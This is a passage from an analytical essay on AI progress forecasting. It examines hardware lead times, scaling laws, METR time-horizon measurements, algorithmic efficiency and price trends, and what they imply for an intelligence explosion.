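AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind presented in 2025, works on a wider range of problems. A language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic test scores them, and the best versions become the starting point for the next round. One of its proposals removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in an upcoming Google chip, although Google's ordinary design software found the same improvement later in the process. Its larger gains came from making better use of existing chips. It sped up one important routine by 23 per cent, which cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1 per cent, and an improved scheduling rule recovered 0.7 per cent of the company's computing capacity.

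These gains are small compared with the trend. When price-performance grows by 49 per cent a year, a 1 per cent saving equals about nine days of ordinary progress, and 0.7 per cent equals six. To double the pace of hardware progress, AI would have to find a 1 per cent saving every nine days, in a field where keeping up Moore's law already takes about eighteen times as much research effort as in the early 1970s. Today's systems are far more capable than those behind AlphaEvolve in 2025, so its results are a lower bound on what AI can contribute and a poor guide to the maximum.

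Manufacturing and construction times would also limit the gains from faster design. The table gives typical times for a leading AI chip and the buildings it depends on.

| Stage | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Design a new chip | 2–3 years |
| Process the wafers | about 3 months |
| Test, package and assemble | about 10 weeks |
| Install in an existing data centre | a few weeks to 3 months |
| Build a gigawatt-scale data centre | about 2 years |
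| Build a chip factory | 3–4 years |

The ten-week figure is Epoch AI's assumption for the time between a finished wafer and a finished chip, within a range of 8 to 14 weeks. TSMC's first factory in Arizona is a rough example for the last row. Construction began in 2021, and volume production began in late 2024.

These times change the arithmetic of Yudkowsky's series. Suppose a new chip takes 24 months to design and 8.5 months to make and install, and each generation doubles the speed of the AI designers but not of the factory. The first generation takes 32.5 months, the second 20.5, the third 14.5 and the fourth 11.5. Because the intervals never fall below 8.5 months, they no longer add up to a finite total. Instead of reaching a singularity, growth approaches an exponential rate of about 2.7-fold a year. Sales of AI compute already grow almost that fast because spending is rising.

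Chip companies now offset part of the delay by working on several generations at once, which is how Nvidia can release new designs every year or two. A feedback loop gains less from this overlap, because each design team has to wait for the faster chips that the previous team designed. If every doubling also required a new factory, each generation would take more than three years, and the loop would improve chips more slowly than they improve today. Machines could shorten that time only by building factories faster or by finding improvements that existing factories can make.

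## Convert computing power into capability

One of the best chips of 1972 had 3,500 transistors, and one of the best of 2022 had 114 billion. Thorstad points out that if intelligence had grown in proportion to hardware, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent in those fifty years. He expects many readers to find this implausible. He says that anyone who accepts it should explain what kind of intelligence has grown so much, and why more of it would make a machine proportionally better at designing other machines.

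Even the figure's meaning is unclear. Saying that one thing is some number of times another requires a scale with equal units and a true zero. Length has both. Celsius has equal units but an arbitrary zero, so 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI capability lacks even equal units. One more point on a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, may reflect a small improvement or a huge one. If so, scores can rank models, but they can't establish whether AI is "improving exponentially" or "hitting the wall".

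Defining intelligence helps only a little. Thorstad mentions a definition by the AI researcher François Chollet, who takes intelligence to be how efficiently a system acquires new skills, allowing for what it already knew and how much practice it had. This efficiency is in principle a ratio, but its value depends on which tasks the tester picks and how the tester rates their difficulty. In practice, forecasters measure performance on particular tasks, and their conclusions about the return to compute depend heavily on the tasks and the units.

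### Exponential computing, linear gains

In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022), Neil Thompson, Shuning Ge and Gabriel Manso used long historical records to compare performance in five fields with the computing power used. Chess and Go were traditional showpieces of computing, while weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration mattered to the economy. They estimated that computing power could explain between 49 and 94 per cent of the improvement, depending on the field.

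Thorstad relies mainly on the finding that in all five fields, performance rose roughly in a straight line while computing power grew exponentially. Each doubling of computing power therefore added only a roughly fixed amount to performance, whereas economists usually assume that doubling an input multiplies the output by a fixed factor.

In chess, a large increase in computing power lets a program look only a few moves further ahead. A typical position offers about 35 legal moves, and the program has to consider the replies to each of them. Good pruning cuts the effective number of choices to about six, but each extra move of lookahead, counting each player's moves separately, still multiplies the work by six. A thousand times the computing power therefore adds fewer than four moves. Weather forecasting has a similar problem. Halving the spacing of a three-dimensional grid gives eight times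 as many points and requires about twice as many time steps, so the work grows about sixteenfold. Small errors in the starting data also grow roughly exponentially, so each extra day of useful forecast requires much more precise data than the last.

The study has two weaknesses as evidence about machine intelligence. Computers and algorithms improved over the same decades, so a statistical fit may attribute to hardware some gains that came from better algorithms. The straight lines also depend on the choice of units, as Felten's argument from chess ratings did. Thorstad anticipates the objection that none of these measures quite measures intelligence. He invites critics to propose a better one that shows consistent exponential growth, and in 2024 he knew of no plausible candidate.

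He goes too far, though, in saying that if intelligence grows less than proportionally with computing power, exponential growth in intelligence would require super-exponential growth in computing power. That is true if intelligence grows with the logarithm of computing power, but not if it grows with, for example, the square root. The square root of a quantity that doubles every year still grows exponentially, doubling every two years. A forecaster therefore needs to know which relationship holds.

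### What ten times the compute does to error

Researchers have directly measured the relationship between computing power and capability in language models. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Its loss is the average of −ln q, where q is the probability it gave the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero.

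A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its compute, size and data. Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues published the best-known early set in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). When developers spend compute efficiently, they found, loss follows a power law:

L = (C₀ / C)^0.05

C is the training compute and C₀ is a constant. Multiplying compute by ten multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, which is an 11 per cent reduction. Halving the loss takes about a million (2^20) times as much compute.

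This formula implies that loss can fall all the way to zero, which can't be right because nobody can predict every word of a text. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at Google DeepMind added a floor in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). Provided that developers enlarge the model and its training data together, their fit implies roughly

L = 1.69 + kC^−0.154

where k is a constant and 1.69 is the part of the loss that no model can remove. By this fit their own model, Chinchilla, had a loss of about 1.94, or 0.25 above the floor. Ten times the compute would bring it down to about 1.86. The total falls by only 4 per cent, but the part that can fall at all shrinks by 30 per cent.

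| Increase in compute | Loss remaining, 2020 formula | Loss above the floor remaining, 2022 formula |
|---|---|---|
| 10× | 89% | 70% |
| 1,000× | 71% | 35% |
| 1,000,000× | 50% | 12% |
| 33,000,000× | 42% | 7% |

On either formula, a 33-million-fold rise in compute, like Thorstad's, removes most of a model's error but makes the model far less than 33 million times better. Thorstad notes that this also falls short of Chalmers's assumption that each gain in intelligence brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems.

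The position of the floor is uncertain. In 2024, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI re-estimated the 2022 formula from the published data and put the floor at about 1.82, only 0.16 below Chinchilla's loss. Analysts who agree on every measured loss could therefore still disagree about how much of the possible improvement a model has achieved.

A small fall in loss can also mean a large gain in capability. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, released in November 2026, gives the losses of the company's main models on its own internal code. GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99, and GPT-4 had 0.91. A later model, with a loss of about 0.76, began to produce groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics. If the losses use natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the correct token rose only from 37 to 47 per cent between the first of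 these models and the last, yet the models went from fluent conversation to settling questions mathematicians had long thought about.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and the post's author, says it was not at all clear in advance that these abilities would appear at these losses. He expects more "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. He also suggests that as loss nears its floor, progress will appear to slow, but each small improvement will bring a larger leap in intelligence. That is plausible, but it would let someone describe almost any slowdown as hidden progress, so a forecaster should check it against performance on tasks.

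Loss also fails to reflect some large gains in capability. By OpenAI's own account, step-by-step reasoning makes a model far more capable without lowering its loss. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss of OpenAI's models barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. He attributes the company's gains in those years almost entirely to training after the first stage and to the shift to models that reason before they answer.

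### Compute spent on practice and on thinking

Those later gains come from using compute in two other ways. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems, a program scores the results, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. At inference, when people run the finished model, it can use more compute for a longer chain of reasoning or for several attempts. In September 2024 OpenAI showed that o1, its first reasoning model, gained roughly the same amount of accuracy on a mathematics exam with each tenfold increase in either kind of compute, though such gains can't continue indefinitely because accuracy can't exceed 100 per cent.

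Devvrit Khatri, Lovish Madaan and colleagues fitted a curve with a ceiling in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), a study that used more than 400,000 hours of processor time. Their formula gives the success rate R on a set of test problems:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the success rate at the start, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. A model that starts at 0, with a ceiling of 60 per cent and B = 1, scores 30 per cent at C_mid. Ten times as much compute raises the score to 55 per cent, and the next tenfold increase raises it to just over 59. The same tenfold increase can therefore look like a breakthrough at C_mid and a dead end near the ceiling. The researchers found that some changes to the training method raise the ceiling, while many others only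 help the model approach it sooner.

Bradley Brown and colleagues found in *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) that the share of problems solved at least once kept rising as the number of attempts grew by four orders of magnitude. On a set of real software faults, one open model fixed 15.9 per cent with a single attempt and 56 per cent with 250. If each attempt had the same 15.9 per cent chance of fixing any fault, 25 attempts would have fixed almost 99 per cent. The model fixed far fewer, even with 250 attempts, because some faults were nearly impossible for it and extra attempts at those were mostly wasted.

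Both methods depend on something that can recognise a right answer. Software tests and proof checkers do this with little compute, which helps explain why AI has improved so quickly at programming and mathematics. When success is hard to define or takes months to confirm, as when choosing a research direction, developers can't convert compute into capability at the same rate.

### How small gains in accuracy add up

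The strongest reply to the claim of diminishing returns is that a test of short questions hides what accuracy is worth over a long task. Suppose a task consists of n steps, each succeeds independently with probability p, and one mistake ruins the whole. The chance of finishing is pⁿ. Setting it to one half gives the length of task that the system completes half the time:

n = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

| Success rate per step | Steps completed half the time | Steps completed 80% of the time |
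|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.5% | 138 | 45 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

When p is close to 1, n is about 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles n. Raising p from 99 to 99.9 per cent would add less than one point to a benchmark score, but it makes the longest feasible task ten times as long.

Akshit Sinha, Arvindh Arun and colleagues tested this argument in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025). To separate carrying out a plan from devising one, they gave language models both the plan and the facts. At each turn, the model had to look up numbers in a list it had received and add them to a running total. Larger models kept the total correct for many more turns, even when small models were almost perfect on a single turn.

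In the experiment, accuracy per step also fell as the task went on, although the formula treats it as constant. This happened partly because models were more likely to make mistakes when the context contained their earlier ones. Making the models larger did not fix this, but letting them reason before answering largely did. Assuming a constant p therefore overestimates a model's chance of success if its errors lead to more errors, and underestimates it if the model notices and corrects them, since a single mistake then no longer ruins the task.

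If errors per step fell with compute as quickly as loss above the floor does in the 2022 formula, a thousandfold increase in compute would make the feasible task about 2.9 times as long. With training compute growing fivefold a year, task length would grow exponentially at 28 per cent a year, far more slowly than compute. Errors on a real task need not fall at the same rate as loss on the next token, so the actual growth rate has to be measured.

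### Time horizons

A year after Thorstad's article appeared, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, supplied the kind of measure he had asked for. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed measuring a model by its time horizon. This is the length of task the model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled human needs. The horizon indicates how difficult a task the model can handle. A model with a two-hour horizon usually finishes a two-hour task much sooner than a person would, and it can't necessarily work unattended for two hours.

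METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures a model's time horizon. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do self-contained tasks in software, machine learning and computer security, and averages the times of those who succeed. Each AI model then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time, and the horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50 per cent. A thousand one-hour problems still count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could each solve one at the same time. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals the next problem.

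According to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), the horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about 3 hours for GPT-5 in 2025, a factor of about 5,400. The doubling time has since shortened. METR (2026) revised its set of tasks in January, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added much harder tasks in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

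| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| All models since 2019, revised tasks | 196.5 days | 3.6× |
| Models since 2023, original tasks | 165.3 days | 4.6× |
| Models since 2023, revised tasks | 130.8 days | 6.9× |
| November 2026 | about 3.6 months | 10× |

The best public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers. The compute of the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, so a tenfold annual rise in the horizon means that it has recently grown faster than training compute, roughly as compute's 1.4th power. Larger training runs can't be the only cause, and better algorithms also contributed. Even so, exponential growth in compute has brought more than linear gains in at least one measurable ability.

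This doesn't prove that intelligence is growing exponentially. The logarithm of the horizon grows linearly, and the data don't show whether the horizon or its logarithm has the equal units that Lewis asks for. Going from one second to two and going from one week to two are both one doubling, but the second may be a far greater achievement. It may also be a lesser one, if a model that can work for a week already has most of what it needs to work for two.

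METR's data also show that the model of equal, independent steps is too simple. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. If length alone determined difficulty, its success rate would have been similar on all of them. The model of independent steps also implies that the horizon at 80 per cent reliability is about a third of the horizon at 50 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 per cent horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes, so its 80 per cent horizon should have been 93 minutes. The measured figure was 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

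Long horizons are hard to measure because suitable tasks are scarce. As models improved, they failed few of the tasks in the older set, and METR warned that its results above 16 hours were unreliable. Lee reports a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The ends of that interval are almost four doublings apart, or about a year of progress at the current pace. The November tasks raised the limit, but comparing results from different sets of tasks mixes progress in AI with changes in the test.

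Critics worry more about what the tasks leave out. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* objects that METR timed a small, unrepresentative group of people on contrived problems. A computer scores every answer, no task involves dealing with other agents, and few tasks include a penalty for mistakes or a scarce resource that the model must use sparingly. METR concedes much of this. It compares its human testers to new hires who don't know the project, finds that models succeed less often on messier tasks, and expects horizons in different kinds of work to differ by several orders of magnitude. But it has also found that horizons in other fields grow at similar rates from very different starting points. These objections therefore weaken claims about what AI can do today more than they weaken the evidence for the trend.

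In its November update, METR tried to test models on work that needs judgement. It asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Designing a useful test is an ordinary part of AI research, so a model with a 27-hour horizon on checkable tasks can still fail completely at an important part of the job.

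### A measure for the question at hand

A forecaster doesn't have to settle what intelligence is, because the loop behind an intelligence explosion depends on how much research AI does. Any intelligence score is an intermediate step that drops out of the calculation. Suppose every tenfold increase in compute adds 100 points to some index, and every 100 points doubles the research a system does. A thousandfold increase in compute then multiplies research by eight. Another analyst might use a scale on which intelligence rises tenfold with every tenfold increase in compute. On that scale, each tenfold gain in intelligence doubles research, so a thousandfold increase in compute still multiplies research by eight.

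The rule is to choose the measure closest to the ability to do AI research, because only the ability to design intelligent machines feeds the loop, and to express it in units that exist outside the test, such as hours of skilled work or dollars. Thorstad's criticism of Chalmers supports this choice. Chalmers had argued that a small difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average person was the difference between producing a computer and producing nothing important. Thorstad replies that many people in Turing's day may have been cleverer than he was but were far worse at designing intelligent machines.

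Economic models often avoid the problem by tracking efficiency, meaning how much work a given stock of chips can do. Ord points out that these models describe a labour explosion, in which the number of AI researchers grows but their intelligence doesn't. Labour can grow in proportion to compute, because a thousand times as many chips can run a thousand times as many copies of a model. But Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, notes that if labour were all that counted, enough first-year computer science students could replace Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

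Tadepalli therefore defines capability as the share of AI research tasks that AI can perform, and estimates the growth of that share from METR's horizons. This requires an assumption about how many research tasks are long. Suppose that the number of tasks longer than a given time is inversely proportional to the square root of that time. If the horizon becomes ten times as long, 32 per cent of the tasks that were out of reach remain so, and if it becomes a hundred times as long, 10 per cent do. So as the horizon grows exponentially, the share of tasks that AI can do rises more and more slowly towards 100 per cent. This method probably overstates the share, because AI also fails some shorter tasks, as METR's test-design exercise showed.

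METR has also tried to measure research ability in money. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI system and human researchers achieve the same improvement. The AI is better value only below that budget. METR used a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which volunteers had already cut the training time from 45 minutes to under two. From interviews with two leading participants and estimates by an AI model, METR calculated that people needed about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500, for each further 1 per cent speedup. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each. Two of them, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, achieved real speedups of about 1 and 1.5 per cent, and the estimated expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. A single contest that experts had already worked on extensively is a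 narrow basis for a forecast, and stronger models have appeared since. The method is still the right kind, because it includes the costs of failed ideas, compute for experiments and running the AI.

Another approach is to infer research labour from results at the laboratories. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, concludes from recent evidence that a moderate rise in a general capability index brought a large rise in quality-adjusted AI research labour. If that is right, the index can rise in a straight line while research labour, the quantity that matters for an explosion, grows rapidly.

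Records of real work are better still. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often the company's agents completed research tasks on their own. The first two rows below are its figures. The other two come from drawing a curve of the kind METR uses through those figures, with each band of task lengths placed at its midpoint on a logarithmic scale.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
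| Success on tasks of 2–4 human hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 human hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied horizon at 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied horizon at 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

A curve fitted to two points is crude, especially at 80 per cent, which lies far outside the data, but the contrast is still useful. The implied 50 per cent horizon is about a twelfth of the 27 hours that METR found on its checkable tasks, but it doubled in about five months, not much more slowly than METR's trend. The implied 80 per cent horizon hardly changed. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports the same pattern from the companies' data. He finds that estimates based on METR's chart at 80 per cent success are 33 times the horizon observed inside OpenAI and 41 times the one inside Google, and that the gap is widening.

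The average also combines very different success rates for different kinds of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35 per cent of those that involved launching one, and 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to serve a finished model to users.

The appropriate reliability level depends on how much time a failure wastes. If a program can score the result in minutes, a 50 per cent success rate is often good enough, because a laboratory can run several attempts and keep the best. If a mistake shows up only after a month-long training run, the 80 per cent figure is more relevant, though even that may be too low a standard.

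## Separate the contribution of ideas from that of hardware

Larger training runs can't explain all of the recent growth in METR's time horizon. The rest comes from software advances. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines these as better data, algorithms, code and research processes. A laboratory can use a software advance almost immediately, whereas a better chip takes years to design and make. But software advances are harder to forecast because ideas, unlike transistors, can't be counted.

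### Chalmers and Sutton on the bottleneck

Chalmers judged in 2010 that the main obstacle to human-level AI was software, not hardware, because more compute helps little if nobody knows what to run on it. Hardware had improved for decades, but he thought no one had come close to finding the right algorithms. He would have been surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years, though he put the chance of it arriving before 2100 at over one half.

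Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, drew almost the opposite lesson from seventy years of AI research in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, he wrote, researchers built their own knowledge of the subject into their programs, which helped for a while. Then general methods that used far more computing power overtook those programs. Sutton singled out two such methods, search and learning, because both keep improving as computing power grows.

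The two views conflict less than they seem to. Search and learning are ideas too, and somebody had to find versions of them that worked. Sutton claims that the ideas that last are the ones that can make use of more compute. If he is right, an idea's value depends on how much hardware there is, so a forecaster can't give it a fixed value and add that to the value of the hardware. Testing this requires a way to measure what ideas contribute.

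### The same score with less compute

The usual measure is algorithmic efficiency, or how little compute is needed to reach a fixed capability. The forecaster holds the score fixed and asks how much less compute a newer method needs. AlexNet, a neural network that recognised objects in photographs, transformed computer vision in 2012. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI found that by 2019 researchers could match its accuracy with one forty-fourth of the training compute. The annual gain is the seventh root of 44:

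44^(1/7) ≈ 1.7

Developers can use such a gain in efficiency to save money or to build a stronger model. Multiplying efficiency by training compute gives "effective compute", the amount of compute the old method would have needed to get the same result. If compute grows fivefold in a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows fifteenfold.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) applied this approach to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. It estimated that the compute needed to predict text with a given accuracy had halved about every eight months, a total gain of roughly 22,000-fold. Training compute grew about ten-million-fold in the same period. Measured in orders of magnitude, software contributed 4.3 and training compute 7, so software accounts for 38 per cent of the growth in effective compute.

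The estimate is fragile. It assumes that every laboratory had equally good software in any given year, which is clearly false. The economist Parker Whitfill argues that this could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower. Anson Ho, the lead author, concedes in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) that the objection may be devastating. With updated data, the 95 per cent interval for the annual gain runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold.

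A simpler method is to find models with similar scores and measure how quickly the compute used to train them falls. This can give absurd results when there are few models to compare. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. At that pace, efficiency would improve by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, in a year. Comparing models released further apart gives a more sensible estimate. OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scored far higher on a test of general knowledge, which implies a two- to fivefold gain a year.

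Ho reviewed the published estimates, and his best guess is that training efficiency rises tenfold a year when all stages of training are counted, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50. He doubts that new algorithms alone could do this. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 are almost six years apart, so a tenfold annual gain would make the later model about a million times as efficient, yet their designs are not very different. He thinks much of the gain comes from better training data, including text that stronger models write for weaker ones to learn from. DistilBERT, an early model trained to imitate a larger one, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's capability with 3 per cent of the training compute. That 3 per cent excludes the compute used to train the larger model, so savings of this kind don't show that anyone could have built the strongest model with less compute.

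### What a falling price contains

Prices are easier to observe than training compute, and they have fallen even faster. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest price of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, and found that it fell 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question.

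This 13-fold fall in price reflects more than gains in algorithmic efficiency. Chips also deliver more operations per dollar each year, and the first company to reach some level of performance can charge extra until rivals catch up. Prices fall when that premium disappears or when a company decides to sell at a loss, even if nobody has had a new idea.

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) tried to remove the effects of both competition and falling hardware prices. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the price of a given score fell five- to tenfold a year among the models that offered the best value. To account for competition, they looked at open models, whose prices should stay close to the cost of computing because any company can download and run them. They then divided by the fall in hardware prices, which left a gain of about threefold a year.

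Roodman and Bye's data allow a rough check. The price of achieving a given score falls 75-fold a year when the score is first reached, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later, when most of the early premium has presumably gone. Dividing 4.7 by the recent 1.49-fold annual growth in hardware price-performance leaves a 3.2-fold annual fall that hardware does not explain.

| What falls, at a fixed score | Factor per year | What the figure includes besides better algorithms | Source |
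|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, 2012–2023 | 3 | better data, effects of larger scale | Ho and colleagues |
| Training compute, all stages, best guess in 2026 | 10 | better data, help from larger models | Epoch AI |
| Price of running a model, 2024–2025 | 5–10 | hardware, competition | Gundlach and colleagues |
| The same for open models, hardware removed | 3 | better data, help from larger models | Gundlach and colleagues |
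| Price of running a model, past five years | 13 | hardware, competition | Roodman and Bye |

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) points out that three sources put the halving time at six to eight months: Ho's 2024 estimate, the threefold gain for open models, and a guess of about fourfold a year by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. This agreement is weak support because Ho's figure is about training a model and the open-model figure is about running one. The two can change at different rates, for example if a developer trains a small model for longer so that it takes less computing power to run.

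Falling prices can also hide rising spending. The cost of running the best available models on a benchmark rose three- to eighteenfold a year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. When Gundlach and colleagues held the cost constant, performance on the science test improved only about half as fast. Some of the improvement that looks like better software therefore comes from spending more on computing.

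### Ideas that pay only at scale

The estimates so far assume that an improvement reduces compute by the same proportion at every model size, so a method that halves the compute for a small model also halves it for a large one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption by rebuilding old methods and training models with them again.

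The researchers started with a small modern Transformer. This design, introduced at Google in 2017, underlies today's language models and relates all the tokens in a passage to one another directly. The researchers replaced one component at a time with an older version and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. They tested activation functions (the simple formulas each artificial neuron applies), ways of encoding word order, ways of keeping the network's internal values in a stable range, schedules for the size of each training step, and optimizers, which turn errors into adjustments. Most of the newer versions reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and the choice among common schedules made almost no difference.

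They also compared the Transformer with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time and carries a memory forward. Multiplying the separate gains, including the gain from switching designs, predicts a total improvement by a factor of 21.7. When the researchers tested all the changes together, they measured a factor of only 7.9, because some improvements solve the same problem. Adding published estimates for better data, improved ways of splitting text into tokens, and "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only part of the network for each token, raises the total to 76, still far below 22,000.

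Most of the missing gain appeared when they made the models larger. The two designs followed different scaling laws, where C is training compute in operations:

- Transformer: L = 1.9 + 86.2 C^−0.093
- LSTM: L = 1.9 + 39.7 C^−0.067

Solving each formula for C gives the compute needed to reach a chosen loss. For a loss of 5.3, the Transformer needs (86.2 / 3.4)^(1/0.093) operations.

| Loss to reach | Transformer | LSTM | Ratio |
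|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 | 1.3 × 10¹⁵ | 8.5 × 10¹⁵ | about 7 |
| 4.4 | 3.4 × 10¹⁶ | 8.4 × 10¹⁷ | about 25 |

The exponents here are rounded, and Gundlach and colleagues report ratios of 7.9 and 29. They estimate that the Transformer's advantage was about 77-fold at the scale of the largest models of 2017. Later refinements to the Transformer and changes to the optimizer made little difference to its exponent, which was 0.089 for a version with 2017-style components.

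The 2022 formula of Hoffmann and colleagues for balancing model size against training data was a second innovation that became more valuable with scale. Developers who followed the 2020 scaling laws of Kaplan and colleagues would have made their models too large for their training data, and this mistake would have wasted more computing power as budgets grew.

Extrapolated to the compute of 2023, the gains since 2012 come to 3,360-fold:

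| Source of the gain | Factor | Share of the total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Correct balance of model size and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6 | 12% |

Two innovations therefore account for 88 per cent of the gain, and most of their value comes from larger training runs. The remaining 2.6-fold gain over eleven years is 9 per cent a year, slower than the growth in computing power per dollar. For models trained with 10¹⁶ operations, all the new algorithms together would have given about a 20-fold gain, compared with 32-fold from ten years of Moore's law.

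A forecaster should therefore allow for efficiency gains that come from larger training runs rather than new ideas. If nobody had improved the Transformer after 2017, its advantage over the LSTM would still have grown every year as training runs got larger, and a chart would have shown steady "algorithmic progress". In a similar example from Gundlach and colleagues, mixture-of-experts Transformers seem to gain 63 per cent a year when compared with LSTMs, although their advantage over ordinary Transformers is a constant factor of two.

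The largest Transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, or adjustable numbers, while GPT-3 has 175 billion. Extrapolating over several orders of magnitude makes the total very sensitive to the exponents. If the gap between the two exponents were 25 per cent smaller or larger, with the measured loss at 10¹⁶ operations unchanged, the total would be 485 or 35,860 instead of 3,360. An earlier version of the study put the total at 6,930. The researchers didn't test changes in data themselves, and they included no innovations after 2023, so they missed reasoning models. Ho adds that capabilities improved in the year before he wrote without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale.

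The share due to scale is more robust than the total, since the same two innovations dominate under all the exponents tested. This finding conflicts with the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, who looked for changes in the scaling exponents and judged them negligible. But they compared models from many laboratories that differed in dozens of ways, and a controlled experiment is better at detecting a difference in exponents.

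### Why the ideas needed the hardware

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, express the extreme case in a formula. If A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute, then

capability = min(A, T) × T

If A and T are both 100, capability is 10,000. A better algorithm that raises A to 1,000 doesn't change capability, because the smaller of the two numbers is still 100. If more compute then raises T to 1,000 as well, capability reaches 1,000,000. Without the better algorithm, the same increase in compute would have raised capability only to 100,000, so the algorithm makes capability ten times higher on the new hardware.

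In an intelligence explosion, a million AI researchers might therefore invent excellent algorithms and still have to wait for enough training compute to benefit from them. They might not recognise their best ideas, because a method that works best at large scale can look mediocre in a small test. Ho suggests that reasoning training would plausibly have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2.

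Cunningham and colleagues' second explanation is that researchers may have found ideas that help at large scale because compute was growing, which made those ideas worth looking for. With a fixed stock of chips, they might have looked for ways to get more out of a small training run, and found them. We can't tell from the historical record which explanation is right, because compute has grown throughout the period these studies cover. Anyone who forecasts rapid software progress on fixed hardware is relying on the second explanation, or on better data, whose benefits may depend less on scale.

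### How much of the time horizon came from software

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, tried to separate the contributions of ideas and hardware to METR's trend. They first estimated what extra compute does when the algorithms stay the same, using two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models in each family differ in size but were trained by nearly the same methods. Within these families, the time horizon rose roughly as the 0.454th power of training compute, so ten times the compute made it about 2.8 times as long.

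They then assumed that efficiency and compute multiply, so that both affect the horizon with the same power:

growth of horizon = 0.454 × (growth of compute + growth of efficiency)

These growth rates are in natural logarithms. Since they knew how fast the horizon and compute had grown, they could solve for efficiency, and the answer was 1.265, or about 3.5-fold a year. Tadepalli attributes to them a software share of 46 per cent. That share follows if training compute grew about 4.4-fold a year, which is 1.48 in logarithms:

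1.265 / (1.265 + 1.48) = 0.46

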